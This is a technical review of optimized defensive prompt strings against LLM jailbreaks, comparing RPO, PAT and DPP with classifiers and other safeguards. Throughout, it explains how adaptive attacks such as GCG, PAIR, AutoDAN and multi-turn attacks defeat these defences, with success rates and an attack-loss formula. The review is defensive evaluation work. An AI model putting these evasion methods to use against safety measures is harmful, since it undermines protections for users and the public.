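The search is a one-off expense of a few hours on one data-centre GPU for RPO. Mo and colleagues name the same type of GPU but give no running time. A rough comparison is possible from the number of times each program runs the model to score candidates:

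- RPO: 64 candidates on 25 requests for 500 steps, or 800,000 runs, plus the cost of generating jailbreaks.
- PAT: 512 candidates on 25 requests for the attack string and on 50 messages for the prefix, for 100 rounds, or 3.84 million runs.
- DPP: up to about 7.7 million runs, if the program scores 64 candidates on two messages in each of six rounds per cycle, for 100 cycles on each of 100 pairs.

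These totals leave out the gradient calculations in RPO and PAT. DPP needs no gradient calculations, but it uses GPT-4 to rewrite sentences, and Xiong and colleagues call the cost of this considerable.

A developer may have to repeat the search whenever the model changes, since each model in Mo and colleagues' transfer tests was safest with its own prefix. A company that uses another firm's model may not be told about every update.

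Testing the new string can take more computing than finding it. Mazeika and colleagues measured 20 minutes per prompt for GCG, so attacking all 400 of HarmBench's text requests would take about 133 GPU-hours. Win-rates varied among DPP's three suffixes, which is a good reason to run several searches for each new model. Every candidate then needs its own tests for attacks and over-refusal.

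## What is left when the attacker optimizes against the defence?

A developer has to choose a defensive string before the attacks arrive. An attacker can then search for a jailbreak that works with the string in place. Against a defensive suffix s, the search looks for

a* = argmin over a of [−log p(c | x, a, s)]

where x is the harmful request, c is a compliant answer and a is the attack string. The suffix is just a constant in this formula. Suppose an old attack string gives the compliant opening a probability of 61%, and the suffix cuts this to 5%. The adversarial loss has then risen from 0.5 to 3.0. If a new search with the suffix in place lowers it to 0.7, the probability is back up to 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

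A public suffix is a convenient target because attacks found on one copy of the model should work on every service that runs the same model and suffix. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) has this problem because Zhou and colleagues released their suffixes for Llama-2 and Starling.

### A lesson from image recognition

Researchers defending image classifiers had the same difficulty years earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that few of the defences designed to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded, and that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be wrong.

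In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. The researchers got around all thirteen, but no single strategy would have worked against every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that someone has to tune them to each defence.

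By this standard, running an ordinary attack with the defensive string added to the prompt is only a start, and it is most of what the three founding teams did. The defence is weak if such an attack succeeds, but a failure may only mean that the attack was weak.

### The inventors' own tests

The three teams tested RPO, Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) and Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) under rather different conditions:

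| | RPO | PAT | DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | Full access to the defence | The model's weights and the defence | Access to the model with the string in place |
| GCG budget | 500 steps, 512 candidates each | 100 rounds, 512 candidates each | 500 steps, 512 candidates each |
| PAIR budget | Up to 90 prompts per request | 5 rounds | Up to 25 prompts per request |
| Requests | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | AdvBench |
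| Judge | Llama Guard | Refusal phrases; GPT-4 for PAIR and TAP | Refusal phrases |
| Handwritten reminder tested too? | No | No | Yes |

The budgets for PAT are the ones that Mo and colleagues list for their attacks in general. Each cell below gives three attack success rates (ASRs): with no defence, with the string against static attacks, and with the string against adaptive attacks.

| Defence and model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
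|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, Vicuna-13B | 58% → 0% → 1% | not tested | 82% → 16% → 20% | not tested |
| RPO, Llama-2-7B | 2% → 0% → 0% | not tested | 4% → 0% → 0% | not tested |
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | 92% → 1% → 23% | 72% → 5% → 37% | 79% → 1% → 21% | 55% → 2% → 18% |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | 36% → 0% → 12% | 20% → 2% → 9% | 60% → 1% → 15% | 47% → 1% → 13% |
| DPP, Llama-2-7B | 55% → 4% → 12% | 64% → 10% → 11% | not tested | not tested |
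| DPP, Mistral-7B | 99% → 2% → 39% | 97% → 3% → 47% | 100% → 4% → 84% | 100% → 2% → 84% |

**PAT** still reduced the ASR under adaptive attack, but by less. Averaged over the four attacks on Vicuna, the prefix reduced the ASR by 97% in the static test and by 67% in the adaptive one. On Llama-2, the reductions were 98% and 70%. Mo and colleagues call this reliable robustness, though they list weaker protection against adaptive attackers as a limitation.

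An attacker who tried all four methods on Vicuna would succeed on at least 37% of requests. If the methods succeeded independently, the figure would be 69%. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because some requests are easier for every method.

**RPO** seems to have lost almost none of its protection when attackers optimized against it. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20%, which could easily be chance. However, Zhou and colleagues left the AIM role-play template out of this test. An adaptive attacker can still use that template, which had succeeded on 70% of requests to the same model with the suffix in place.

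RPO had the lowest attack success rates in the adaptive comparison, even though two competing defences, SmoothLLM and rephrasing, faced only ordinary attacks. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to adapt attacks to these two. They did tailor GCG to the perplexity filter, and GCG's success rate on Vicuna rose from 1% to 14%.

**DPP** averaged 15.9% over four adaptive attacks on Llama-2. Two are in the table, and the others are ICA (16%) and the Catastrophic attack (24.7%). The Catastrophic attack leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each next token. Xiong and colleagues left out PAIR and TAP because neither is very effective against Llama-2 even without a defence.

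The handwritten Self-Reminder averaged 24.1% in the same test, Goal Prioritization 34.6% and RPO 52.6%. So DPP's optimized suffix did have an advantage over one handwritten sentence, but it depended on which suffix the search produced:

| Text added on Llama-2 | Static average | Adaptive average |
|---|---|---|
| DPP, polite request | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| DPP, instruction to ignore harmful rules | 4.3% | 16.8% |
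| DPP, near-paraphrase of Self-Reminder | 2.5% | 23.9% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 24.1% |

The DPP suffix with the best static result had the worst adaptive result, and its average was almost the same as that of the sentence it resembles. A developer who chose by static ASR would have picked the wrong suffix. The two averages cover different attacks, so the ranking might change if both covered the same ones.

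Some of the adapted attacks were also weaker than the originals. Against the RPO suffix, ICA's success rate fell from 42% to 36% and AutoDAN's from 28% to 17%. An adaptive attacker can still use the original prompts, so adapting should never lower the success rate. The adaptive averages therefore understate what a sensible attacker would achieve.

On Mistral, DPP's average ASR rose from 2.0% in the static test to 46.9% in the adaptive one. Against DPP, PAIR and TAP each succeeded on about 84% of requests, compared with 100% against Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization and the default system prompt.

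These last figures could be too high or too low because they rely on phrase matching. PAIR may drift towards a milder request that the model has no reason to refuse, and phrase matching would count the harmless answer as a successful attack. It could also miss harmful answers that include the apology dictated by the suffix. But phrase matching produced both the 4% and the 84%, so most of the rise probably comes from the attacks.

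### Zero or 92 percent?

The worst conflict in this literature concerns adaptive GCG against the RPO suffix on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 0%. Xiong and colleagues downloaded the released suffix for the same model and measured 92%. The tests differed in several ways:

| | Test that found 0% | Test that found 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | First 100 from AdvBench |
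| Judge | Llama Guard | Refusal phrases |
| System prompt | One sentence asking for a harmless and helpful assistant, in the printed examples | Llama-2's default prompt removed |
| Place of the suffix | After the user's message in normal use; unclear for this attack | After the attack string |
| Search budget | 500 steps, 512 candidates each | 500 steps, 512 candidates each |
| GCG's success without the suffix | 2% | 55% |

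The budget can't explain the gap, since it is the same in both tests. The requests probably can't either, because the search for the suffix used AdvBench requests, so testing it on AdvBench should have helped it.

The judges differ a lot, but probably not enough to explain the gap. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, Llama Guard missed about 61% of harmful answers. If all 92 answers had been harmful, it would have flagged about 36 of them. At that error rate, a score of 0 would be unlikely if more than about seven answers were harmful. The judge alone would therefore explain the gap only if at least 85 of the 92 answers counted as successes were not harmful.

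The system prompt also affects the attack success rate. Llama-2's default prompt reduced static GCG's success rate from 55% to 36%. If it weakened adaptive GCG in the same proportion, the 92% success rate would fall to about 60%.

In the test that found 0%, GCG succeeded on only 2 of 100 requests without any defence, so even a useless suffix could have scored at or near zero. This result is too weak to contradict the 92%. HarmBench would have been a better test, because GCG succeeded on 31.9% of its requests to the same undefended model, but Zhou and colleagues ran the adaptive test only on JailbreakBench.

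Their Vicuna result is harder to dismiss. GCG's success rate there was 58% without a defence and 1% with the suffix, even after 500 steps of adaptation. The order of the strings may explain this. They describe searching for the suffix with the jailbreak placed after it, whereas in normal use the suffix comes last. If the adaptive attack used one order during its search and the other in the final test, it would not really have adapted to the defence, and its success rate would be close to the static attack's. The two rates are close, at 1% and 0%. This is a guess, but anyone with the attack strings could check it quickly.

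The 92% is also questionable because it is far above the 55% for the undefended model, which would mean that the suffix made Llama-2 easier to attack. Sampling error can't explain a 37-point difference. A general fault in the attack program is unlikely, because the same program succeeded on only 12% of requests against DPP and 21% against Self-Reminder.

The cause may be specific to gibberish. A reply to two garbled strings could be too confused to contain an apology, and phrase matching would then count the attack as successful. But the static test also combined two garbled strings, and the same suffix and judge gave only 19% there. Perhaps the suffix really helps an attacker who searches with it in place, for instance by giving the attack more unusual text to work with.

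The easiest way to make progress would be to rescore the answers behind the 92% with a better judge. A fuller test would run GCG with and without the suffix, under both system prompts, and score every answer with both judges. That would take four sets of attacks, or about 133 GPU-hours for 100 requests at 20 minutes per prompt.

### An outside test of RPO

A later evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), supports the higher figure. It tested twelve defences, including RPO but not PAT or DPP, with attacks tuned to each one. The team included Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

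The attacker had a large amount of computing power because the test was meant to show whether a defence could be overcome at all, not how much effort it would take. On HarmBench, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and a gradient-based attack 96%. The successful attacks were also checked by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the automatic scoring.

This is much better evidence than either of the earlier GCG tests. The requests came from a benchmark where Zhou and colleagues had themselves reported lower attack success rates with RPO, people had checked the successful attacks, and two quite different methods gave nearly the same result. The original 0% therefore seems to reflect how the suffix was tested rather than how well it works.

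This result doesn't show that the suffix had no effect. In their account of this test, Nasr and colleagues don't name the protected model or give its undefended ASR. If the attacks would have succeeded on 99% of requests anyway, the suffix barely changed the final success rate, but it could still have made each success slower. Suppose a suffix raises the number of attempts needed from 10 to 1,000. An attacker with a budget of 10,000 would succeed in both cases, while one with only an evening might not. But Nasr and colleagues think a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs shouldn't count as secure.

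They also noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defences. The prompt-based defences included two handwritten ones against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Static attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

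Nasr and colleagues write that adversarial training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the attacks are optimized inside the training loop. RPO does generate new attacks during its search, but its shortened GCG runs may have been little better than a fixed set of attacks.

PAT's search uses an attacker with more resources, which might explain its moderate results in Mo and colleagues' own test. But *TAO-Attack* reports a much less favourable result, with attacks on PAT succeeding 80% of the time.

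### Can the developer keep the string secret?

Mo and colleagues' grey-box setting assumes that real attackers don't know the defensive string, since developers can add it to messages on their own servers, where attackers can't see it.

Security researchers usually assume instead that the attacker may know everything about a system except a secret key, a convention that Nasr and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883. A defensive string could be kept secret like a key, and there are roughly 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, far too many to guess. But a jailbreak can work without the attacker ever learning the string, whereas nobody can read an encrypted message without the key.

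In Xiong and colleagues' adaptive version of PAIR, the program adds the suffix after the attacking model has written its prompt. The attacking model receives its own earlier prompts, the replies and a score for each, but never the suffix. It still succeeded on about 84% of requests to Mistral, using at most 25 prompts per request. The rise from 4% to 84% therefore came from access to the defended model's replies, which every chatbot user has, so keeping the suffix secret would have made no difference.

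It is less clear how much PAT benefits from keeping its prefix secret. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 1% in Mo and colleagues' main test and 21% in the adaptive one, but they don't say whether PAIR received the defended model's replies in the main test. If it did, secrecy may account for the 20-point difference. If PAIR only replayed prompts written for the undefended model, ordinary users could reach 21% without knowing the prefix.

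Keeping the suffix secret should help more against GCG, because that attack needs the whole prompt to compute its gradients. But GCG also needs the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret already prevents attackers from running GCG directly on its model. If the weights are public, an attacker can run a private copy without the suffix. Keeping the suffix secret then matters mainly for a service that runs an open model and offers something a private copy lacks, such as access to a company's files.

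Results on MELON, a related defence, give a rough idea of how much secrecy can help. MELON tries to detect prompt injection by running the model a second time with a hidden task in place of the user's request. If the model uses its tools in the same way both times, the instructions probably came from the attacker's text. On Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy helped somewhat, but most attacks succeeded despite it. MELON works very differently from a defensive string, so the 19-point difference may not apply here.

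Hidden text also tends to leak. Users have often persuaded chatbots to repeat their system prompts, and Zhou and colleagues saw models mention the RPO suffix without being asked. A string placed next to every user message is especially exposed. After a leak, the developer is relying on a public string, possibly without knowing it.

### Can the developer keep changing it?

Rotating the string is a better idea than keeping one secret forever, because a leaked string soon becomes useless to an attacker. A developer could replace the string every week, or choose one at random from a collection for each message. None of the three founding papers tests either version.

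Replacing the suffix every week would make last week's adaptive attacks closer to static ones. This might help considerably against people who copy jailbreaks from websites, since static attack success rates were mostly low. But an attack found against one suffix may also work against the next, especially if both came from the same search on the same model. A simple test would be to optimize attacks against suffix A, replay them against suffix B, and compare the results with those of attacks optimized against B. Weekly replacement would do little against PAIR, which can start over against each new suffix with 25 messages.

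Random choice gives a persistent attacker several chances. Suppose there are M strings and an attack works against only one of them. If the attacker sends it k times, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵏ

With ten strings, this is 65% after ten attempts and about 90% after 22. A limit on repeated attempts would help, but much of the protection would then come from the limit.

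An attacker who knows the collection can also search for one attack that works against all of it, by minimizing the average loss:

(1/M) · Σ [−log p(c | x, a, sₘ)]

Testing each candidate would take about M times as much computing, so with ten strings a 20-minute GCG run would take more than three hours. The search might also fail more often, since a single attack would have to satisfy all ten conditions. This helps the defence, but the developer would have to run a separate search and separate tests of helpfulness and over-refusal for every string.

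### What would a convincing test look like?

An adaptive test should first show that its attack has a high success rate on the undefended model under the same conditions. Otherwise, a low success rate with the defensive string is very weak evidence that the defence works. For a gradient-based attack, the researcher should also report the adversarial loss at the end of the search. If the loss is still falling after 500 steps, the search stopped too early. If the loss is very low but the model still refuses, the attack may have been optimizing the wrong prompt, for example because the strings were in the wrong order.

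A request should count as broken if any attack succeeds on it, including the old static ones. Scoring this way would have exposed the AIM result for RPO and removed the odd cases in which adapting an attack made it weaker.

Evaluations should report attack success as a curve over the attacker's budget, not just at one budget. Five rounds of PAIR succeed on 21% of requests against PAT on Vicuna. If every new set of five rounds had the same independent chance of success, the rate would reach 61% after four sets in total. In practice it would probably rise more slowly, because the requests left after the first set tend to be harder. A curve that levels off at 25% would be good evidence for a defence, but one still rising at the last measurement would not.

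Automated attacks aren't enough to test a defence either. In a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. They recommend that inventors spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try. A defensive string is easy to test this way because anyone can paste it into a prompt.

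People should also read a sample of the answers, because optimized attacks can exploit an automatic judge. They should run the same attacks against a handwritten reminder and random text, as in a static test.

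## Is a defensive string worth adding to other defences?

Even a string that attackers can defeat might be worth having alongside other defences. Which ones a developer can use depends mainly on how much of the model the developer controls:

| Defence | Access it needs | What it adds to each message | What it handles best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive string | Ability to add text to the prompt | 15–20 tokens | Replayed jailbreaks |
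| Perplexity filter | The user's message | One run of another language model | Gibberish suffixes |
| SmoothLLM | The message and the model's answers | Several complete answers | Gibberish suffixes |
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities and a second model fine-tuned to refuse | Runs of the second model for the first few tokens | Replayed jailbreaks of several kinds |
| Prefix Guidance | Control over how the answer begins | About 50 extra tokens and a small classifier | Replayed jailbreaks of several kinds |
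| Safety training | The weights | Nothing | Attacks similar to those in the training data |
| Separate classifier | The message, the answer or both | One run of the classifier | Most attacks that fit in a single message |

Prefix Guidance uses most of its extra computation on harmless messages, because it has to restart those answers. Zhao and colleagues also had to fine-tune the classifier, and generated 1,550 harmful instructions to prepare their defence.

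A developer who combines a perplexity filter with a gibberish string has to run the filter before adding the string. Otherwise the filter may block harmless messages because of the developer's own text.

### RPO in an independent benchmark

Xu, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Bag of Tricks*, tested Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and five other defences against seven attacks. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the seven attacks:

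| Defence | Vicuna-13B, AdvBench | Vicuna-13B, MaliciousInstruct | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| RPO | 27.1% | 27.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| Self-Reminder | 32.9% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 9.1% | 27.1% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Extra safety training | 33.7% | 30.7% | 22.3% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial training | 40.3% | 36.9% | 19.1% | 18.6% |
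| Unlearning | 69.7% | 57.3% | 18.3% | 13.3% |

RPO did slightly better than the handwritten Self-Reminder on Vicuna and much worse on Llama-2. The AutoDAN attack accounts for most of the difference on Llama-2. With the RPO suffix, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 32% to 54% on AdvBench and from 19% to 59% on MaliciousInstruct. Without AutoDAN, RPO and Self-Reminder would tie on MaliciousInstruct at 5.8%.

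A 40-point rise on 100 requests is too large to be due to chance, so the suffix may have made this model easier to attack. But Xiong and colleagues found that RPO made AutoDAN less successful on Llama-2 whether or not they adapted the attack to the suffix, so adaptation alone doesn't explain why the results conflict.

The three methods that change the weights did little to protect Llama-2, which Meta had already trained to refuse. That training seems to have protected better than the RPO string, since fewer attacks succeeded against undefended Llama-2 than against Vicuna with RPO.

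Some of the other results look unstable. GPTFuzz, an attack that rewrites handwritten templates, succeeded against Vicuna defended by SmoothLLM 4% of the time on AdvBench and 84% on MaliciousInstruct. The two datasets are too similar to plausibly explain such a large gap.

The choice of judge matters even more. AmpleGCG is a language model trained to write suffixes like those from GCG. On Vicuna with the RPO suffix, its success rate on AdvBench was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 0% when GPT-4 judged the answers. Combining a gibberish attack with a gibberish defence apparently produces many answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. Xiong and colleagues also relied on refusal phrases when they measured 92% for adaptive GCG, so that figure looks less reliable.

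### Filters and classifiers

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared nine guardrails, their term for systems that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals without changing its weights. They left out prompt-based defences such as Self-Reminder, so their figures show what a string would have to compete with. GPT-4o was the judge, and only the top rating of 5 counted as a success. These are averages over nine attacks for some of the guardrails, with each classifier reading only the user's message:

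| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 15.6% |

The perplexity filter blocked 96% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna but only 38% of those made for Llama-3. It blocked none of the AutoDAN prompts.

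SmoothLLM's result on Llama-3 probably understates how well it works. Its average attack success rate was higher than the undefended rate because of ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages and whose success rate apparently rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. SmoothLLM also left exactly 89.3% of ActorAttack conversations unblocked, so the program may have counted every unblocked conversation as a successful attack. Without ActorAttack, SmoothLLM's average would be 23.0%, compared with 23.8% for no defence.

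GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons about a message before classifying it, had the lowest average attack success rates. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a conversation and revise it as they go. X-Teaming succeeded more than 90% of the time against almost every guardrail. Without it, GuardReasoner's average would be 3.7% on Llama-3 and 5.8% on Vicuna, compared with 15.2% and 58.1% for no defence.

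Defensive strings may have the same weakness, since the founding papers' tests concentrated on attacks that fit into one message.

Good classifiers have drawbacks too. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless but suspicious-sounding messages when it was given only the message, and fewer than 5% when it was also given the model's answer. Including the answer means waiting for the model to finish writing it.

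These comparisons probably overstate how well many defences work, because most of the attacks were static. Newer work such as *TERM* (2026), which proposes another defence, still replays the same jailbreaks against every defence it compares.

### A trap for the attacker's search

Du and colleagues took a different approach to adversarial suffixes. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune the model so that a search like GCG's is drawn towards suffixes that don't work. They choose 100 rare "trap" strings, then train a small set of additional weights with four aims:

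1. A suffix containing a trap has a lower adversarial loss than a similar suffix without one, so the search prefers it.
2. That loss is still too high for a harmful answer to be likely.
3. The gradient points towards trap tokens, so they appear on the attacker's shortlist.
4. The model answers a trap suffix with something harmless that isn't a refusal. An attack that checks only for refusal phrases then stops too early.

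A further term preserves ordinary answers. If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix may contain a trap, which the developer can detect.

Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three open models, with 100 requests for each pairing. The average attack success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (Their abstract gives the figure as "below 0.01%", apparently a misreading of the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) But the 1% figure counts a successful jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap. In total, 124 of the 1,500 attempts (8.3%) produced a jailbreak, and 109 of those were traceable.

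A reduction from 53% to 8.3% is still large, but tracing prevents harm only if the developer blocks the message before the user receives the answer. Blocking could affect harmless messages too, because Du and colleagues describe setting the detection threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which up to 20% of ordinary prompts would exceed. They took both the training and test requests from JailbreakBench and don't describe a split between them, so the model may have seen the test requests during training.

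They then let GCG avoid some or all of the traps on Qwen-2.5-7B. No attack succeeded, but the test used only 25 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as 14%. GCG had also been one of the weaker attacks on this model, succeeding 28% of the time before the defence was added, compared with 94% for a random-search attack.

In the same static tests, WildGuard and GuardReasoner kept the average attack success rate at or below 1% without changing the protected model, but they needed about 16 to 29 gigabytes of GPU memory and added 2 to 12 seconds per message. TrapSuffix needed 16 megabytes and added almost no delay. But it requires access to the model's weights, which a defensive string does not, and it is designed to stop only attacks that search for a suffix.

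### Do two layers fail on the same messages?

Suppose a string and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between the failures,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% · ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Even at 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

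Mistakes on harmless messages also accumulate. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of them, the two together block between 2% and 4%.

The results of Wang and colleagues allow a rough test of independence between a classifier and the model's own refusals. This is relevant to strings because a string also works by making the model refuse. Both models received the same handwritten jailbreaks and the same harmful requests in Bengali:

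| Attack, model and classifier | Succeeds on the model alone | Gets past the classifier | Expected past both if independent | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard | 7.8% | 56.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Handwritten, Vicuna-13B, Llama Guard | 47.4% | 56.3% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Bengali, Llama-3-8B, WildGuard | 4.4% | 79.7% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Bengali, Vicuna-13B, WildGuard | 25.4% | 79.7% | 20.2% | 18.7% |

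On Llama-3, the failures overlapped more than they would have if they were independent. WildGuard blocked a fifth of the Bengali requests but didn't reduce their success rate, presumably because the model would have refused the blocked ones anyway. On Vicuna, the classifiers helped more than expected.

A likely reason is that Llama-3 already refuses obvious attacks, so the ones that get past it are well disguised and tend to get past a classifier too. Vicuna answers many obvious attacks that a classifier easily catches. If a string makes a model like Vicuna refuse those attacks, some of the string's benefit will disappear once the developer adds a classifier. Testing the string alone would then overstate how much it adds to the combination.

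Combining defences helps more when they have different weaknesses. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, blocked all of the handwritten jailbreaks in this benchmark but let through 96% of the prompts that TAP wrote for Vicuna. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), Prompt Guard also cut the success rates of many attacks to nearly zero but did poorly against some others. None of the eight external defences the paper tested stopped every attack.

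A string that stopped TAP would therefore complement Prompt Guard well. RPO is a doubtful candidate. In a test by Xu and colleagues on Vicuna, TAP's success rate fell only from 32% to 22% with RPO, a difference of five requests. The prefix from Prompt Adversarial Tuning looks more promising, since it stopped nearly all static TAP attacks on a smaller Vicuna model.

### What would a developer gain?

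Several AI companies have published guardrail classifiers. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes OpenAI's moderation tool, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Readers can't tell from these publications which safeguards a particular product uses. They also can't tell from the survey whether companies use optimized strings, because it covers only guardrails, and a company that used one would have a good reason to keep it secret.

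A defensive string is most useful to a small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. The company can't retrain the model or change how the model picks tokens, and it may not want to pay for a GPU to run a large classifier. It can add 20 tokens to each message within minutes and remove them just as quickly if users complain. Many attackers only copy jailbreaks from the internet, and strings have often worked well against those. Because a string is so easy to add and remove, it is worth using even if it stops only some of these attacks.

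The case against an optimized string is that the same company has easier options, such as writing a reminder by hand or running a small classifier like Prompt Guard. Neither requires access to the model's weights. An optimized string has to work better than these to justify the search, and it often loses much of its advantage once an attacker targets it. It is also tied to a model version, so an update can weaken the protection without anyone noticing. The AutoDAN results on Llama-2 suggest that a string can also help an attacker.

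To decide whether the string is worth adding to a particular product, a developer could test the model with a classifier and a handwritten reminder, then replace the reminder with the optimized string and test again. Both tests should include attacks on the whole system and a count of wrongly refused messages. The optimized string takes more work to produce than the reminder, so it is worth adding only if it stops attacks that the reminder and classifier let through.
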